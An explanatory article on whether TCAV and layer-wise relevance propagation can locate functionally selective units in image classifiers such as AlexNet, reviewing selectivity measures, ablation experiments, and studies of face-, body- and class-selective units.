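# Can TCAV and layer-wise relevance propagation find the functionally selective units of an image classifier?

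## What are selective units, and what does it mean for a unit to matter?

An image classifier assigns each photograph a class, such as "zebra" or "fire engine", from a fixed list. Many are convolutional neural networks, which compute a long series of intermediate numbers before choosing a class. Each place in the network that holds one of these numbers is a unit. Some units have high values mostly for images of one class, and researchers call these class-selective. A classifier can do just as well without a class-selective unit, so finding selective units is a separate problem from finding the units that matter.

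AlexNet is a much-studied example. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) trained it to sort images into 1,000 classes, using 1.3 million photographs from ImageNet, a labelled collection. It has 60 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Its neuron count is 500,000 in the conference abstract and 650,000 in the journal version, and either is far too many to look at one by one.

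### One image through the network

A photograph of a dog enters the network as a grid of pixels, with three numbers for the colour of each pixel. The first layer contains a set of filters, which are small blocks of weights. The network lays a filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it, sums the products, and adds a constant called the bias. It then applies ReLU (rectified linear unit), a function that turns a negative sum into zero and leaves a positive sum unchanged. The result is the activation of the unit for that filter at that position.

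The network repeats the calculation with the same filter at all the other positions. The units that share a filter make up a channel, so a channel is a rough map of where the filter's pattern occurs in the image. The number of units in a convolutional layer is therefore its width times its height times its number of channels.

AlexNet has five convolutional layers. The filters of each later layer operate on the channels of the layer before, and so they can respond to patterns of patterns. After some of the layers comes max-pooling, a step that keeps only the largest activation in each small neighbourhood and so shrinks the map. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, describe the usual progression: units in lower layers detect textures or shapes, and units in higher layers detect things like dog heads or bicycle wheels. (They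 use "unit" for a whole channel, as many papers do.)

The fully connected layers come next. Their units have no spatial positions, and each unit takes a weighted sum of all the units in the previous layer. The last layer produces one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function then converts the 1,000 logits into probabilities that add up to one. The network's answer is the class with the highest logit.

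Both explanation methods discussed below depend on how a score responds to what happens inside the network, and one of them uses derivatives directly. If the activation of a single unit rose by a tiny amount while the rest of its layer stayed the same, the dog logit would change a little too. The ratio of the logit's change to the activation's change is the derivative of the logit with respect to that unit, and the derivatives for all the units of a layer form the gradient. The gradient describes small changes around the activations that this particular photograph produced. If raising an activation by 0.01 raises the logit by 0.003, cutting the activation from 10 to zero may not lower the logit by 3, because ReLUs in later layers may switch on or off as the activation falls.

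### Selective, decodable, used

The claim that a channel in one of AlexNet's higher layers "fires for dogs" could mean that the channel responds more to dogs than to other things, that one can tell from its activations whether a dog is present, or that the network relies on it to recognise dogs. These claims are easy to confuse, but evidence for one is often not evidence for the next.

The easiest claim to check is that the channel responds selectively. One compares its average activation on images of dogs with its average on other images (there are several formulas for this). The result depends on what those other images show. Neuroscientists have the same difficulty with the human visual cortex, where they locate "face-selective" regions by comparing responses to faces with responses to objects. Ritchie, Wardle and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking category-selectivity in human visual cortex*,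 examined brain-scan data for one such region. The region looked sharply selective when they compared nine kinds of face image with nine kinds of object. When they plotted all 720 kinds of thing in the data, the responses declined gradually with no boundary, and the ten strongest were to animals and body parts as well as some faces. Similarly, a channel that seems selective for dogs when tested only against cars and teapots may in fact respond to fur.

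To find out whether information about dogs is decodable, researchers usually train a linear probe. They run labelled images through the network, record the activations of a layer, and fit a separate linear classifier to predict "dog" or "not dog" from them. If the probe does well on new images, the information is decodable. This can happen without any dog-selective unit, because a probe can combine weak evidence from hundreds of units. *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out that a failed probe is poor evidence that the information is absent.

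A successful probe does not show whether the network uses the information the probe finds. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) attributes this problem to training the probe separately from the network, so that the probe's accuracy describes the activations without reference to the network's original task. In one of the language-model experiments it reviews, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data in which every example had the same value of some linguistic property, which made the property useless for the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' activations. In other experiments, probes extracted a good deal of information even from networks with random weights. *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats the difference between available and used information as well established. Similarly, a probe might well detect dogs in the activations of an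 image classifier that only sorts indoor scenes from outdoor ones.

A channel can respond to dogs and still do nothing for dog recognition. The later layers might give it weights close to zero, or they might pass its signal along two routes that cancel out. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, also mentions information that is left over from earlier processing and that no later computation uses. Watching the channel's activations won't reveal any of this, so one has to interfere with the channel and see what changes.

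### Ablation

The standard way to interfere with a unit is ablation (also called lesioning), which means removing the unit from the computation and measuring the damage. The idea comes from brain research. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (Meyes, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes how neuroscientists damage neural tissue in a controlled way and observe which abilities suffer. In one experiment, removing a specific group of neurons from the visual cortex of cats showed those neurons' role in the development of ocular dominance, the tendency of cells there to favour one eye.

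The operation is much cleaner in a network. Zhou and colleagues set a filter's weights and bias to zero, which silences the channel at every position for every image. They then measure how the network's accuracy changes on held-out images, which it never saw in training. Nothing else in the network has been altered, and the experimenter can restore the channel before testing the next one.

Meyes and colleagues give a small example in which almost everything is visible. Their network had only 20 units in its first hidden layer and 10 in its second, and it recognised handwritten digits with 94.6% accuracy. They removed the units of the first layer one at a time:

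| Unit removed | Fall in overall accuracy | Effect on particular digits |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 12 | 44.5 points | 1, 4, 7 and 9 each fell by more than 80 points |
| Unit 3 | 25.4 points | 5 improved by 5.7 points |
| Unit 19 | 11.6 points | 1 fell much more than any other digit |
| Unit 6 | 1.4 points | little effect |

Unit 19 is functionally selective because removing it harms recognition of one class much more than recognition of the others. Unit 12 matters more to the network as a whole, but removing it hurts recognition of several digits about equally, so it isn't selective for any one of them. The improvement for the digit 5 shows that removal doesn't always do harm. A unit may help the network recognize most digits but make it worse at recognizing one.

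The table also shows why accuracy needs to be measured separately for each class, and this matters more when there are more classes. Zhou and colleagues removed a channel that responds to beds from a version of AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points. A loss of that size in one of 365 classes lowers the average by about 0.06 points, so an experimenter who recorded only the average would have missed it.

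The opposite mistake is to test only the class one has in mind. Prosopagnosia, or face blindness, has long been some of the best evidence that part of the human brain specialises in faces. But Ritchie and colleagues report that when researchers systematically test people with the condition on other things too, they usually find deficits beyond faces. Similarly, if removing a channel lowers accuracy on dogs by 30 points, it is a dog channel only if accuracy on cats, horses and sofas barely falls.

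### Necessary, sufficient, and in what company

Ablation tests whether a unit is necessary, in the sense that removing it does harm. Whether the unit is sufficient is a different matter, and it needs a different experiment: keep the unit, take away the others, and see whether the function survives. Barez and colleagues define a score for each, and both apply equally to one unit or to a group. Written for the recognition of dogs, they are

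necessity = 1 − (accuracy on dogs with the group removed ÷ accuracy on dogs in the intact network)

sufficiency = accuracy on dogs with only the group active ÷ accuracy on dogs in the intact network

Suppose the intact network recognises 80% of dog photographs. If it recognises 20% after the group is removed, the group's necessity is 1 − 20/80, or 0.75. If it recognises 40% when only the group is active, the group's sufficiency is 40/80, or 0.5. Removing the group means replacing its activations with a reference value, often zero. In a classifier like AlexNet, "only the group is active" has to mean that the other units in the same layer are removed, since the image can't reach the group unless the earlier layers are working. Barez and colleagues also describe a gentler test of sufficiency, which is to feed the network a picture without a dog, copy in the group's activations from a picture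 with one, and check whether the answer changes to "dog".

They add a specificity score, which is the size of the effect on dogs divided by the sum of the sizes of the effects on dogs and on a set of comparison classes. If removal causes a drop of 60 points on dogs, 15 on cats and 5 on cars, the specificity is 60/80, again 0.75. They also recommend repeating the necessity and sufficiency tests on random groups of the same size, because removing any 50 channels from a layer will probably hurt dog recognition.

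Necessity and sufficiency come apart in very small networks already. Let A and B be two units that both have activation 1 when a dog is present and 0 otherwise, and let the dog logit be

ReLU(A + B − 1).

With both units in place the logit is 1, and with either one removed it is 0. Each unit is necessary and neither is sufficient. Now let the logit be

1 − ReLU(1 − A − B).

This is also 1 with both units in place. It stays at 1 if either A or B is removed alone, and drops to 0 only if both are removed. Each unit is now sufficient and neither is necessary, but the pair is necessary. An experimenter who removed units one at a time would conclude that this network has no units for dogs.

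Meyes and colleagues found evidence that units in real networks partly cover for each other. Removing two units together did more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each one alone. Barez and colleagues caution that if performance is unchanged after information is removed from a network, the network may still have been using that information, because a redundant copy or another pathway may have preserved the behaviour. A large, class-specific drop in performance is therefore good evidence that a removed unit matters, but the absence of a drop is weak evidence that it doesn't, at least until someone has tried removing it along with others.

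Trying the other groups takes a lot of computation. A layer with 256 channels has 32,640 pairs and about 2.8 million groups of three, and each group requires another run through the test images. A score computed from the intact network would help a great deal if it identified the right units in advance.

### Two methods built for other purposes

Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) both look like candidates for finding selective units, since both assign numbers to what happens inside the network. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV to measure how important a user-chosen concept, such as stripes, is to the network's recognition of a class, such as zebras. The user supplies example images of the concept, and TCAV represents it as a direction in the activations of a whole layer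 and returns one score for the concept and the class.

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) presents LRP as a way to calculate how much each pixel of a single image contributed to the classifier's output for that image. LRP distributes the output score backwards, layer by layer, so every intermediate unit receives a share, called its relevance, before the pixels do.

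Neither TCAV nor LRP was designed to search for individual units. TCAV needs a concept in advance and scores a direction that may involve thousands of units, so *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) classes it with probing, as a method that explains layers rather than neurons. LRP gives every unit a relevance score, but only for one image at a time and as a step towards scoring the pixels. Units can still be ranked by their components in the TCAV direction, or by their LRP relevance averaged over many images of a class. A 2020 lesion study of AlexNet concluded that techniques like TCAV cannot identify some functional selectivity. Whether that is right, and whether LRP does better, depends on how closely the high-scoring units match those whose removal makes the network fail on the class.

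## How is a unit's selectivity for a class measured?

The most direct way to rank a layer's units for a class is by how selectively they respond to it, which requires no explanation method. Researchers measure selectivity in several ways, and the choice of measure often changes which units count as selective.

### Comparing averages

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, adapted a formula from neuroscience:

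class selectivity = (mean for the class − mean for the rest) ÷ (mean for the class + mean for the rest)

A unit's selectivity for a class is the difference between its mean activation on test images of that class and its mean on all other test images, divided by the sum of the two means. A channel's activation on an image is its average over all positions. A unit with a mean of 2.0 on dogs and 0.5 on all other images scores 1.5/2.5, or 0.6. Papers that give one score per unit use the class with the highest mean. That score runs from 0, for a unit with the same mean on every class, to 1, for a unit that is active only on images of one class.

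A few images can determine a unit's mean activation for a class. Suppose a unit has activation 10 on one zebra photograph in 100 and zero on every other image. Its mean is 0.1 for zebras and 0 for the rest, so it gets the maximum score, (0.1 − 0)/(0.1 + 0) = 1, although it does not respond to 99 of every 100 zebras. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, construct a similar example and an opposite one, in which a unit is very active for all classes and slightly more active for one. If its mean is 0.85 for that class and 0.75 for the rest, the unit scores only 0.06, even if every image of that class activates it more than any other image does.

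The formula also averages all the other classes together. Suppose that 100 of a network's 1,000 classes are dog breeds, and that a channel has a mean of 1 for each breed and 0 for everything else. For any one breed, the mean for the rest is 99/999, or about 0.1, so the score is 0.82. The channel responds equally to beagles and poodles, but its score is high for both. Gale and colleagues found something similar in fc7, AlexNet's last layer before the output, where units scored 0.848 on average for their best class and 0.831 for their second best. One unit scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws.

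Another index takes account of how much the activations vary. Baek, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, use it for faces:

face selectivity = (mean for faces − mean for non-faces) ÷ √((variance for faces + variance for non-faces) ÷ 2)

Means of 2.0 and 0.5 give a score of 3 if both standard deviations are 0.5, and a score of 0.5 if both are 3, but class selectivity is 0.6 in both cases. Zhou and colleagues also correlate a unit's activation across images with the probability that the network assigns to the class. This measure takes the network's output into account, but a correlation doesn't show that the unit helped to produce that output.

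### Looking at the strongest responses

Precision is calculated from only the images that activate a unit most, rather than from averages. In 2015, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues measured it by taking the top 60 images for each unit and asking people what the images had in common. If 50 of the 60 show a lamp, the unit's precision for lamps is 50/60, or 0.83. They called a unit an object detector if its precision was above 0.75. Gale and colleagues use the images' class labels instead of human judges. *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) describes a related measure that gives more weight to the labels of images that activate the unit more strongly.

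A unit can have perfect precision and still miss most of the class. Localist selectivity is much stricter and requires every image of the class to activate the unit more than any image outside the class does. (Neuroscientists call a hypothetical brain cell of this kind a grandmother cell.) The graded version is recall at perfect precision, the share of the class's images that activate the unit more than any image outside the class does. If eight of 100 zebra photographs rank above the first non-zebra, the recall is 0.08.

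A unit's informedness for a class is the share of the class's images that activate it above a threshold, plus the share of all other images that activate it below the threshold, minus one. The threshold used is the one that best separates the class from the other images. A unit that separates the class perfectly scores 1, and one that does no better than chance scores 0.

### Matching regions of the image

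A channel has positions, so one can also ask where in an image it responds. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, use a collection of images in which people have labelled 1,197 visual concepts, most of them pixel by pixel. For each channel they find the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the whole collection. They enlarge the channel's map to the size of the image, mark the area above that level, and compare it with the area labelled, say, "bus":

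overlap = pixels in both areas ÷ pixels in at least one of them

with both counts summed over the images. They call the channel a detector for the concept if the overlap exceeds 0.04, which isn't much. If a channel marks 1,000 pixels, buses cover 1,500, and the two areas share 100, the overlap is 100/2,400, or 0.042. The channel passes even though 90% of what it marks isn't bus.

Human raters accepted 71% of the labels for channels that people could interpret in AlexNet's last convolutional layer (conv5). They accepted only 37% in the first layer, partly because the collection has few words for simple patterns. A channel can't get the right label if the concept is missing from the collection, and one channel that a person had described as "horizontal lines" was labelled "crosswalk". *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that only about a quarter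 of the labelled concepts match any unit, and that a match doesn't show whether removing the unit would affect how the network handles the concept.

An experiment by Bau and colleagues bears on that second objection. They replaced the 256 channels of conv5 with 256 random mixtures of the same channels, a rotation of the layer's activation space. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. But the mixtures carry the same information, and a network that undid the rotation in its next step would give the same answers. Individual channels therefore match human concepts much better than arbitrary directions do, but the network's accuracy doesn't depend on that match.

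### The same units under different measures

Gale and colleagues compared these measures on the same AlexNet units. They ran 721,536 correctly classified photographs through the network and recorded 233 channels in conv5, 2,738 units in fc6 (the first fully connected layer) and 2,239 in fc7. In fc7, 1,487 units had a class selectivity above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. No unit in any of the three layers was localist, and the highest recall at perfect precision was 0.08.

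The two most popular measures didn't even agree on the best unit in a layer (precision here is the share among the top 100 images):

| Layer | Unit with the highest class selectivity | Unit with the highest precision |
|---|---|---|
| conv5 | Channel 78: selectivity 0.75, precision 0.05 | Channel 0: selectivity 0.55, precision 0.77 |
| fc6 | Unit 582: selectivity 0.93, precision 0.01 | Unit 1199: selectivity 0.92, precision 0.95 |
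| fc7 | Unit 31: selectivity 0.94, precision 0.11 | Unit 255: selectivity 0.90, precision 0.97 |

Across all units, the correlation between class selectivity and precision was 0.38, and informedness correlated with each of them at about 0.15. One reason these correlations are low is that many units have zero activation on most images. The mean activation for the other classes is then close to zero, so a class needs only a modest mean to get a high selectivity score. Precision depends only on the few images that activate the unit most. For one conv5 channel, people saw dogs in computer-generated images designed to activate it, and the photograph that activated it most was of a retriever, but its highest class selectivity was for monitors.

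Of the 60 images that most activate unit 1199 in fc6, 59 show Monarch butterflies, so the unit is a butterfly detector by the 2015 criterion. But those 59 are only 5% of the 1,241 Monarch photographs in the data, and 72 of the 1,241 don't activate the unit at all. Lowering the threshold includes more Monarchs but also many more images of other things. Gale and colleagues report that over 99% of the images above the threshold with the highest informedness (0.82) are not Monarchs.

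That figure depends heavily on how rare Monarchs are. A threshold that admits 90% of them and only 8% of everything else would also give an informedness of 0.82. About 1,100 Monarchs would pass, along with some 57,600 other photographs, so 98% of the images that pass would not be Monarchs. Even so, Monarchs would be 11 times as common among the images that pass as in the whole collection. Such a unit could be useful to later layers, which can combine it with others.

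Gale and colleagues conclude that AlexNet has no object detectors in its hidden layers, though they grant that this is partly a question of terminology. They think unit 1199 responds to some unknown feature that is more common in Monarchs than in other classes. They have strong evidence against treating a single unit as a classifier for its class, but none of these measures tests whether the network needs the unit.

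Channels that network dissection had labelled performed no better. Gale and colleagues tested 49 "bus detectors" in VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, two later image classifiers, on 100,000 photographs, including 300 of buses. Nearly all the channels had a mean activation more than twice as high for buses as for other images. But no channel had more than 58 buses among the 100 images that activated it most, and the channel with the highest overlap score in one of the networks had no buses among its top 100.

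### The localizer test and its comparison images

Brain researchers find face-selective regions with a localizer, which combines a standard set of images from a few broad categories with a statistical test for a stronger response to one category. The same procedure works on a network, even for categories such as faces that have no output of their own. *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions* (Prince, Alvarez and Konkle, 2024) applied it to a version of AlexNet trained on ImageNet photographs without their class labels. Units selective for faces, bodies, scenes or written words made up 35.7% of layer fc6.

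They also tried a simpler rule, which accepts a unit if its mean for one category is at least twice its mean for each of the others. (A ratio of two to one corresponds to a class selectivity of 1/3.) The rule was stricter than the statistical test in some layers and more lenient in others, but on a new set of images, the units chosen by the two methods had very similar average responses.

A unit's measured selectivity can depend more on the comparison images than on the formula. For example, a unit with mean activations of 2.0 for dogs, 1.6 for cats and 0.1 for cars has a class selectivity for dogs of 0.90 if the other images show cars and 0.11 if they show cats. In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model* (2026), a localizer that compared body parts with objects picked out 309 units in the vision part of a model, but these units responded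 to faces about as much as to bodies. If the comparison images had included faces, many of the units would probably have failed the test. Their preference for bodies was also small, at about a fifth of a standard deviation, although it was statistically significant (p < 0.001).

Even a well-chosen face unit may respond to features that faces share with other things. *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex* reports that face- and scene-selective units in networks trained without labels showed several known preferences of the matching brain regions, including some related to curvature, animacy and real-world size.

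### Selective units in untrained networks

Selectivity can arise without learning. Baek and colleagues gave AlexNet random weights and showed it 200 images each of faces, scrambled faces, hands, horns, flowers and chairs. They called a unit face-selective if it responded more to faces than to each of the other categories, with p < 0.001 for every comparison. Across 100 random networks, they found 250 ± 63 such units in conv5. They counted each position in a channel as a separate unit, so this is about 0.58% of 43,264 units. This is well above chance, since only about 20 units would pass by chance even if faces were compared with a single category at that level.

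Selectivity wasn't limited to faces. One sample had 465 units selective for faces, 772 for horns, and seven for hands. Baek and colleagues tested random networks on ImageNet and found selective units for 39 of the 1,000 classes. The classes with the most units tended to have simple, distinctive shapes. Random filters respond more to some arrangements of light and dark than to others, and the images of some categories happen to share such an arrangement.

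Baek and colleagues also trained a separate classifier to tell faces from other images using the activations of the 465 face-selective units. It did nearly as well as one that used the whole layer, so these units carry decodable information about faces. But the units did not support recognition in the random network, because it had not learned to recognise anything and its classification layers had been discarded. Selective units in trained networks may still have a function, and Prince and colleagues found specific damage when they silenced such units.

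Training also changes how selective the units are. In Baek and colleagues' experiments, the average selectivity of face units fell after ordinary ImageNet training, where faces appear in the photographs but are not a class, and rose when they added faces as a class. Prince and colleagues found a larger difference between trained and untrained networks. In their random AlexNet, 14.6% of the units in fc6 passed the localizer test, and the average test statistic was 6.6, compared with 13.4 in the trained network. The random network's units also did not keep their preferences on a second set of images. Baek and colleagues had reported that their units responded to four new sets of faces, but those sets contained only faces. Prince and colleagues' second set was a harder test because it also had new images for the comparison categories. The units' failure on it suggests that some of the selectivity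 in random networks is specific to the images used to find it.

### Vision with and without language

Counts of selective units also depend on what else a network has learned. *Language learning shapes visual category-selectivity in deep neural networks* (Lu and Wang, 2025) compared two versions of ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier. Both learned to classify ImageNet photographs. One then received further training in which it also had to predict, for each photograph, 768 numbers representing the meaning of a caption. Its classification accuracy stayed at 76.1%, the same as the vision-only network's.

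Lu and Wang used 72 images per category to find selective units and another 72 to check them. A unit had to respond more to its category than to each of the others, including scrambled images, with p < 0.05. These are the shares of selective units at the end of the last convolutional stage:

| Category | Vision only | With language training |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 2.01% | 7.01% |
| Bodies | 1.27% | 5.34% |
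| Places | 0.80% | 3.09% |
| Words | 1.23% | 6.32% |

The total rose from about 5% to 22%, but the selective units became less selective on average, as measured by a formula like that of Morcos and colleagues. Lu and Wang found the same pattern in CLIP, a network trained to match images with their descriptions. They attribute the change to language, which they think spreads information about a category over more units. However, they describe no extra training for the vision-only network in their main comparison, so some of the difference could come from additional training of any kind. The CLIP result doesn't settle this, because CLIP learned from different images as well as from text.

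The number of selective units can thus quadruple while accuracy stays the same and the typical selective unit becomes less selective. Lu and Wang did not ablate any of the units, but they name ablation as the way to find out what the units contribute to recognition.

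## Does removing selective units harm recognition of their class?

Removing a group of selective units usually harms recognition of the images they respond to. Removing one unit often has little effect. Averaging accuracy over all classes can also hide a large drop for one class. Researchers disagreed for several years about whether selective units matter, largely because they removed different numbers of units and measured the damage in different ways.

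### Overall performance

In 2018, Morcos and colleagues tested whether the most selective units are also the most important. They used a small fully connected network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), and a 50-layer ResNet for ImageNet. They set one unit or channel at a time to zero and recorded how much the loss on test images rose. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class, averaged over images. It is more sensitive than accuracy. If that probability falls from 0.9 to 0.8, the loss on the image roughly doubles, from 0.11 to 0.22, but the network still classifies it correctly.

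In the digit network, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095, and removing many of the highly selective units made almost no difference. In the CIFAR-10 network the correlation was −0.428, so removing less selective channels tended to do more harm. In the ImageNet network, selective channels mattered no more than others. The results were similar for mutual information, which measures how much a unit's activation reveals about the class even if the unit responds to several classes. Morcos and colleagues concluded that class selectivity is a poor predictor of importance, that highly selective units might even be harmful, and that explaining networks through such units might mislead.

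Part of the negative correlation comes from pooling the layers. Selectivity rises with depth, and removing channels from early layers does more damage, so a pooled comparison would show a negative correlation even if selectivity made no difference within any layer. When Morcos and colleagues calculated the correlation for each layer separately, the early layers accounted for most of the negative relationship. The later layers, where one would look for a dog channel, showed no relationship.

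### Damage to single classes

Zhou and colleagues studied the same question class by class later that year. They agreed about the average: removing any one channel from the convolutional layers they tested in AlexNet lowered overall accuracy by less than a percentage point. But for more than half of the channels in conv5, removing the channel lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Removing the bed channel described earlier lowered accuracy by 23 points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms. Removing a channel that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points, and also lowered it somewhat on fountains and hot springs.

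Both sets of results can be true, because averaging over classes can reverse the ranking of two channels. Suppose that removing channel X lowers accuracy on each of 365 classes by half a point, while removing channel Y lowers accuracy on one class by 50 points and does not affect the others. Overall accuracy falls by 0.5 points without X and by 50/365, or about 0.14 points, without Y. X looks more than three times as important, although only Y is functionally selective. Ranking channels by overall damage therefore favours those with broad effects. Zhou and colleagues found this pattern in AlexNet, where removing more selective channels reduced overall accuracy less but reduced accuracy on the worst-affected class more.

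Averaging across classes probably explains less of Morcos and colleagues' CIFAR-10 result than of their ImageNet result. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so a 50-point loss in one of them lowers overall accuracy by five points, which is easy to notice.

The largest of 365 changes in accuracy will look big partly by chance, so Zhou and colleagues needed a comparison. They mixed the layer's channels by a random rotation, as in the network dissection experiment, and removed one mixture at a time instead of one channel. Removing a channel lowered accuracy on the worst-hit class more than removing a mixture did, so the specialisation has to do with the channels themselves.

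A channel's selectivity also partly predicts which class its removal will harm most. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict this class from the channel's selectivity for every class. It was right for 38% of the channels in two networks not used in training, far more than the roughly 0.3% expected from random guessing among 365 classes, but it was still wrong for most channels. The bed channel shows how this can happen, since removing it harmed recognition of youth hostels more than recognition of bedrooms.

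Zhou and colleagues then removed channels in groups, using a greedy search. For each class, they repeatedly removed whichever remaining channel lowered accuracy on that class the most. Removing the first five channels lowered accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing the first ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing random channels made a negligible difference. The greedy-search figures may be somewhat too high, because Zhou and colleagues don't mention using separate images to choose the channels and to measure the drop in accuracy. Comparing them with the random groups doesn't correct for this, because the random groups weren't chosen by a search.

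*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) reports a similar experiment on a scene classifier, with a test of sufficiency as well. The researchers measured how much each of the 512 channels in one late layer mattered to each class, and then removed the most or the least important ones together. For ski resorts, they measured how well the network could tell such scenes from others, where guessing gives 50%:

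| Channels removed | Accuracy on ski resorts | Accuracy over all classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important for ski resorts | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Removing just the top four channels lowered accuracy on ski resorts to 64.0%. The results for other classes were similar. Removing a class's top 20 channels lowered accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average, and keeping only those 20 lowered it by 3.6 points.

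Twenty of the 512 channels are thus close to both necessary and sufficient for recognising a class, at least when the task is a yes-or-no question. The researchers found those channels by ablation, so although the experiment shows that small functionally selective groups exist, it doesn't show whether a score computed from the intact network could find them.

### When removal improves performance

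Kanda, Sasaki and colleagues (2020) reported in *Deleting object selective units in a fully-connected layer of deep convolutional networks* that removing selective units can help. They deleted units one at a time from layers fc6 and fc7 of AlexNet and VGG-19. The correlation between a unit's selectivity and the rise in loss was −0.43 in fc6 and −0.09 in fc7 for AlexNet, and −0.32 and −0.10 for VGG-19. They therefore found a negative relationship in a late layer, where Morcos and colleagues had found none.

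The effects were very small. Deleting one highly selective unit lowered the loss by 0.051%, and deleting a less selective one raised it by 0.293%. The test images were also unusually easy, because Kanda and colleagues used only the five images per class that the networks recognised best.

They then took the 597 units in fc6 that were more selective than the median and whose deletion lowered the overall loss. Deleting such a unit typically raised the loss on its preferred class and lowered it on the other classes. The improvement on the other classes follows largely from choosing units whose deletion lowered the overall loss. That choice doesn't explain the harm to the preferred class, which agrees with what Zhou and colleagues found. A likely reason for the lower overall loss is that a unit favouring one class sometimes responds to images of others, and deleting the unit removes this false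 evidence.

Deleting selective units was no longer an advantage when Kanda and colleagues deleted many units at once. The networks then did best if the remaining units were a mixture of selective and less selective ones. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes a similar reversal in a 2018 study by Amjad, Liu and Geiger. They confirmed Morcos and colleagues' result for single units, but when they removed units cumulatively, selectivity appeared mildly beneficial.

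### Training for or against selectivity

A different approach is to train networks that have fewer selective units to begin with. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, argued that ablation can't establish whether a network needs to learn selectivity, because it removes units from a network that developed with them in place. They changed the quantity that training minimises to

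loss = classification loss − α × average class selectivity

The average is over the channels of each convolutional layer and then over the layers. If α is negative, training penalises selectivity, and if α is positive, training rewards it. They trained 20 networks from different random starting points for each setting. Penalising selectivity had these effects:

| Network and images | Selectivity fell by a factor of | Test accuracy |
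|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 1.6 | Rose from 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 3 | No significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 2.5 | No change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 20 | Fell by about 2 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 10 | Fell by about 1 point |

Rewarding selectivity lowered ResNet18's accuracy at every strength tested, to about 25% at α = 5. A check showed that the drop didn't happen because units had gone silent on most images.

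The penalty applies only to individual channels, so training could in principle move the selectivity into combinations of channels instead of removing it. To test this, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the combinations with the highest selectivity. In all but the last two convolutional layers, the maximum they found fell as the penalty grew, so the selectivity there hadn't simply moved. In the last two, the maximum hardly changed. Researchers often look for class-selective channels in late layers like these, and directions that separate the classes could exist there even if individual channels are not selective.

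Leavitt and Morcos concluded that class selectivity in individual units is neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance. This is convincing as a claim about what networks can learn. But a network trained without selective units has learned to do the task another way, so its success doesn't show whether an ordinary network relies on the selective units it has. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* suggests that studying class selectivity in single neurons may be a red herring for understanding how networks function. The training experiments don't justify that suggestion for someone who wants to know which parts a particular trained network uses to recognise dogs.

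### Lesions of whole selective groups

Prince and colleagues removed much larger groups of units in 2024. The network from their localizer experiments was trained without labels and had no class outputs, so they fitted a linear layer that predicted the 1,000 ImageNet classes from the last hidden layer. They penalised large weights so that each class would depend on few units, although the results also held without this penalty. The correct class was among the top five predictions for 61.5% of images. They then silenced all the face-selective units throughout the network and measured the accuracy of every class again. They did the same with the units selective for bodies, scenes and written words.

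None of the 1,000 classes is "face", and the face lesion did the most harm to several dog breeds and to objects that often appear with people, such as seat belts and cradles. The body lesion mainly affected animals and clothing, and the scene lesion affected certain places and large objects. The word lesion hurt recognition of insects, padlocks, wallets and dust jackets. A localizer therefore identifies units by their responses to its own images, and those responses may have little to do with the classes that depend on the units.

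Prince and colleagues used one set of images to choose the ten classes that each lesion hurt most, then measured the damage on another set, which avoids the possible inflation in the greedy search. The face lesion lowered top-five accuracy on its ten classes by an average of 53.2 points, while the scene lesion raised accuracy on those same classes by 2.4 points. Across all 1,000 classes, the damage from one lesion was almost unrelated to the damage from another, with an average correlation of 0.02.

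They also tested whether responses in the intact network predict the damage. For each class, they compared the average activation of a group of units, such as the face-selective ones, with the change in accuracy after removing that group. The correlation averaged −0.57 over the four groups, so classes that activated a group more strongly tended to lose more accuracy when it was removed. The correlation was similar when they removed only the 1% most face-selective units from each layer (−0.54) or only the face-selective units in fc6 (−0.60). For random groups with the same number of units in each layer, it was close to zero.

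A correlation of −0.57 accounts for about a third of the variation between classes, so activation is a useful guide to which classes depend on a group. But removing the group will harm recognition of many strongly activating classes less than expected. The correlation also doesn't identify the important units within the group.

Face-selective units in different layers are connected. When Prince and colleagues silenced those in the first five layers, fc6's responses to faces fell sharply relative to its responses to other categories. The effect of silencing face-selective units throughout the network therefore can't be assigned to any single layer.

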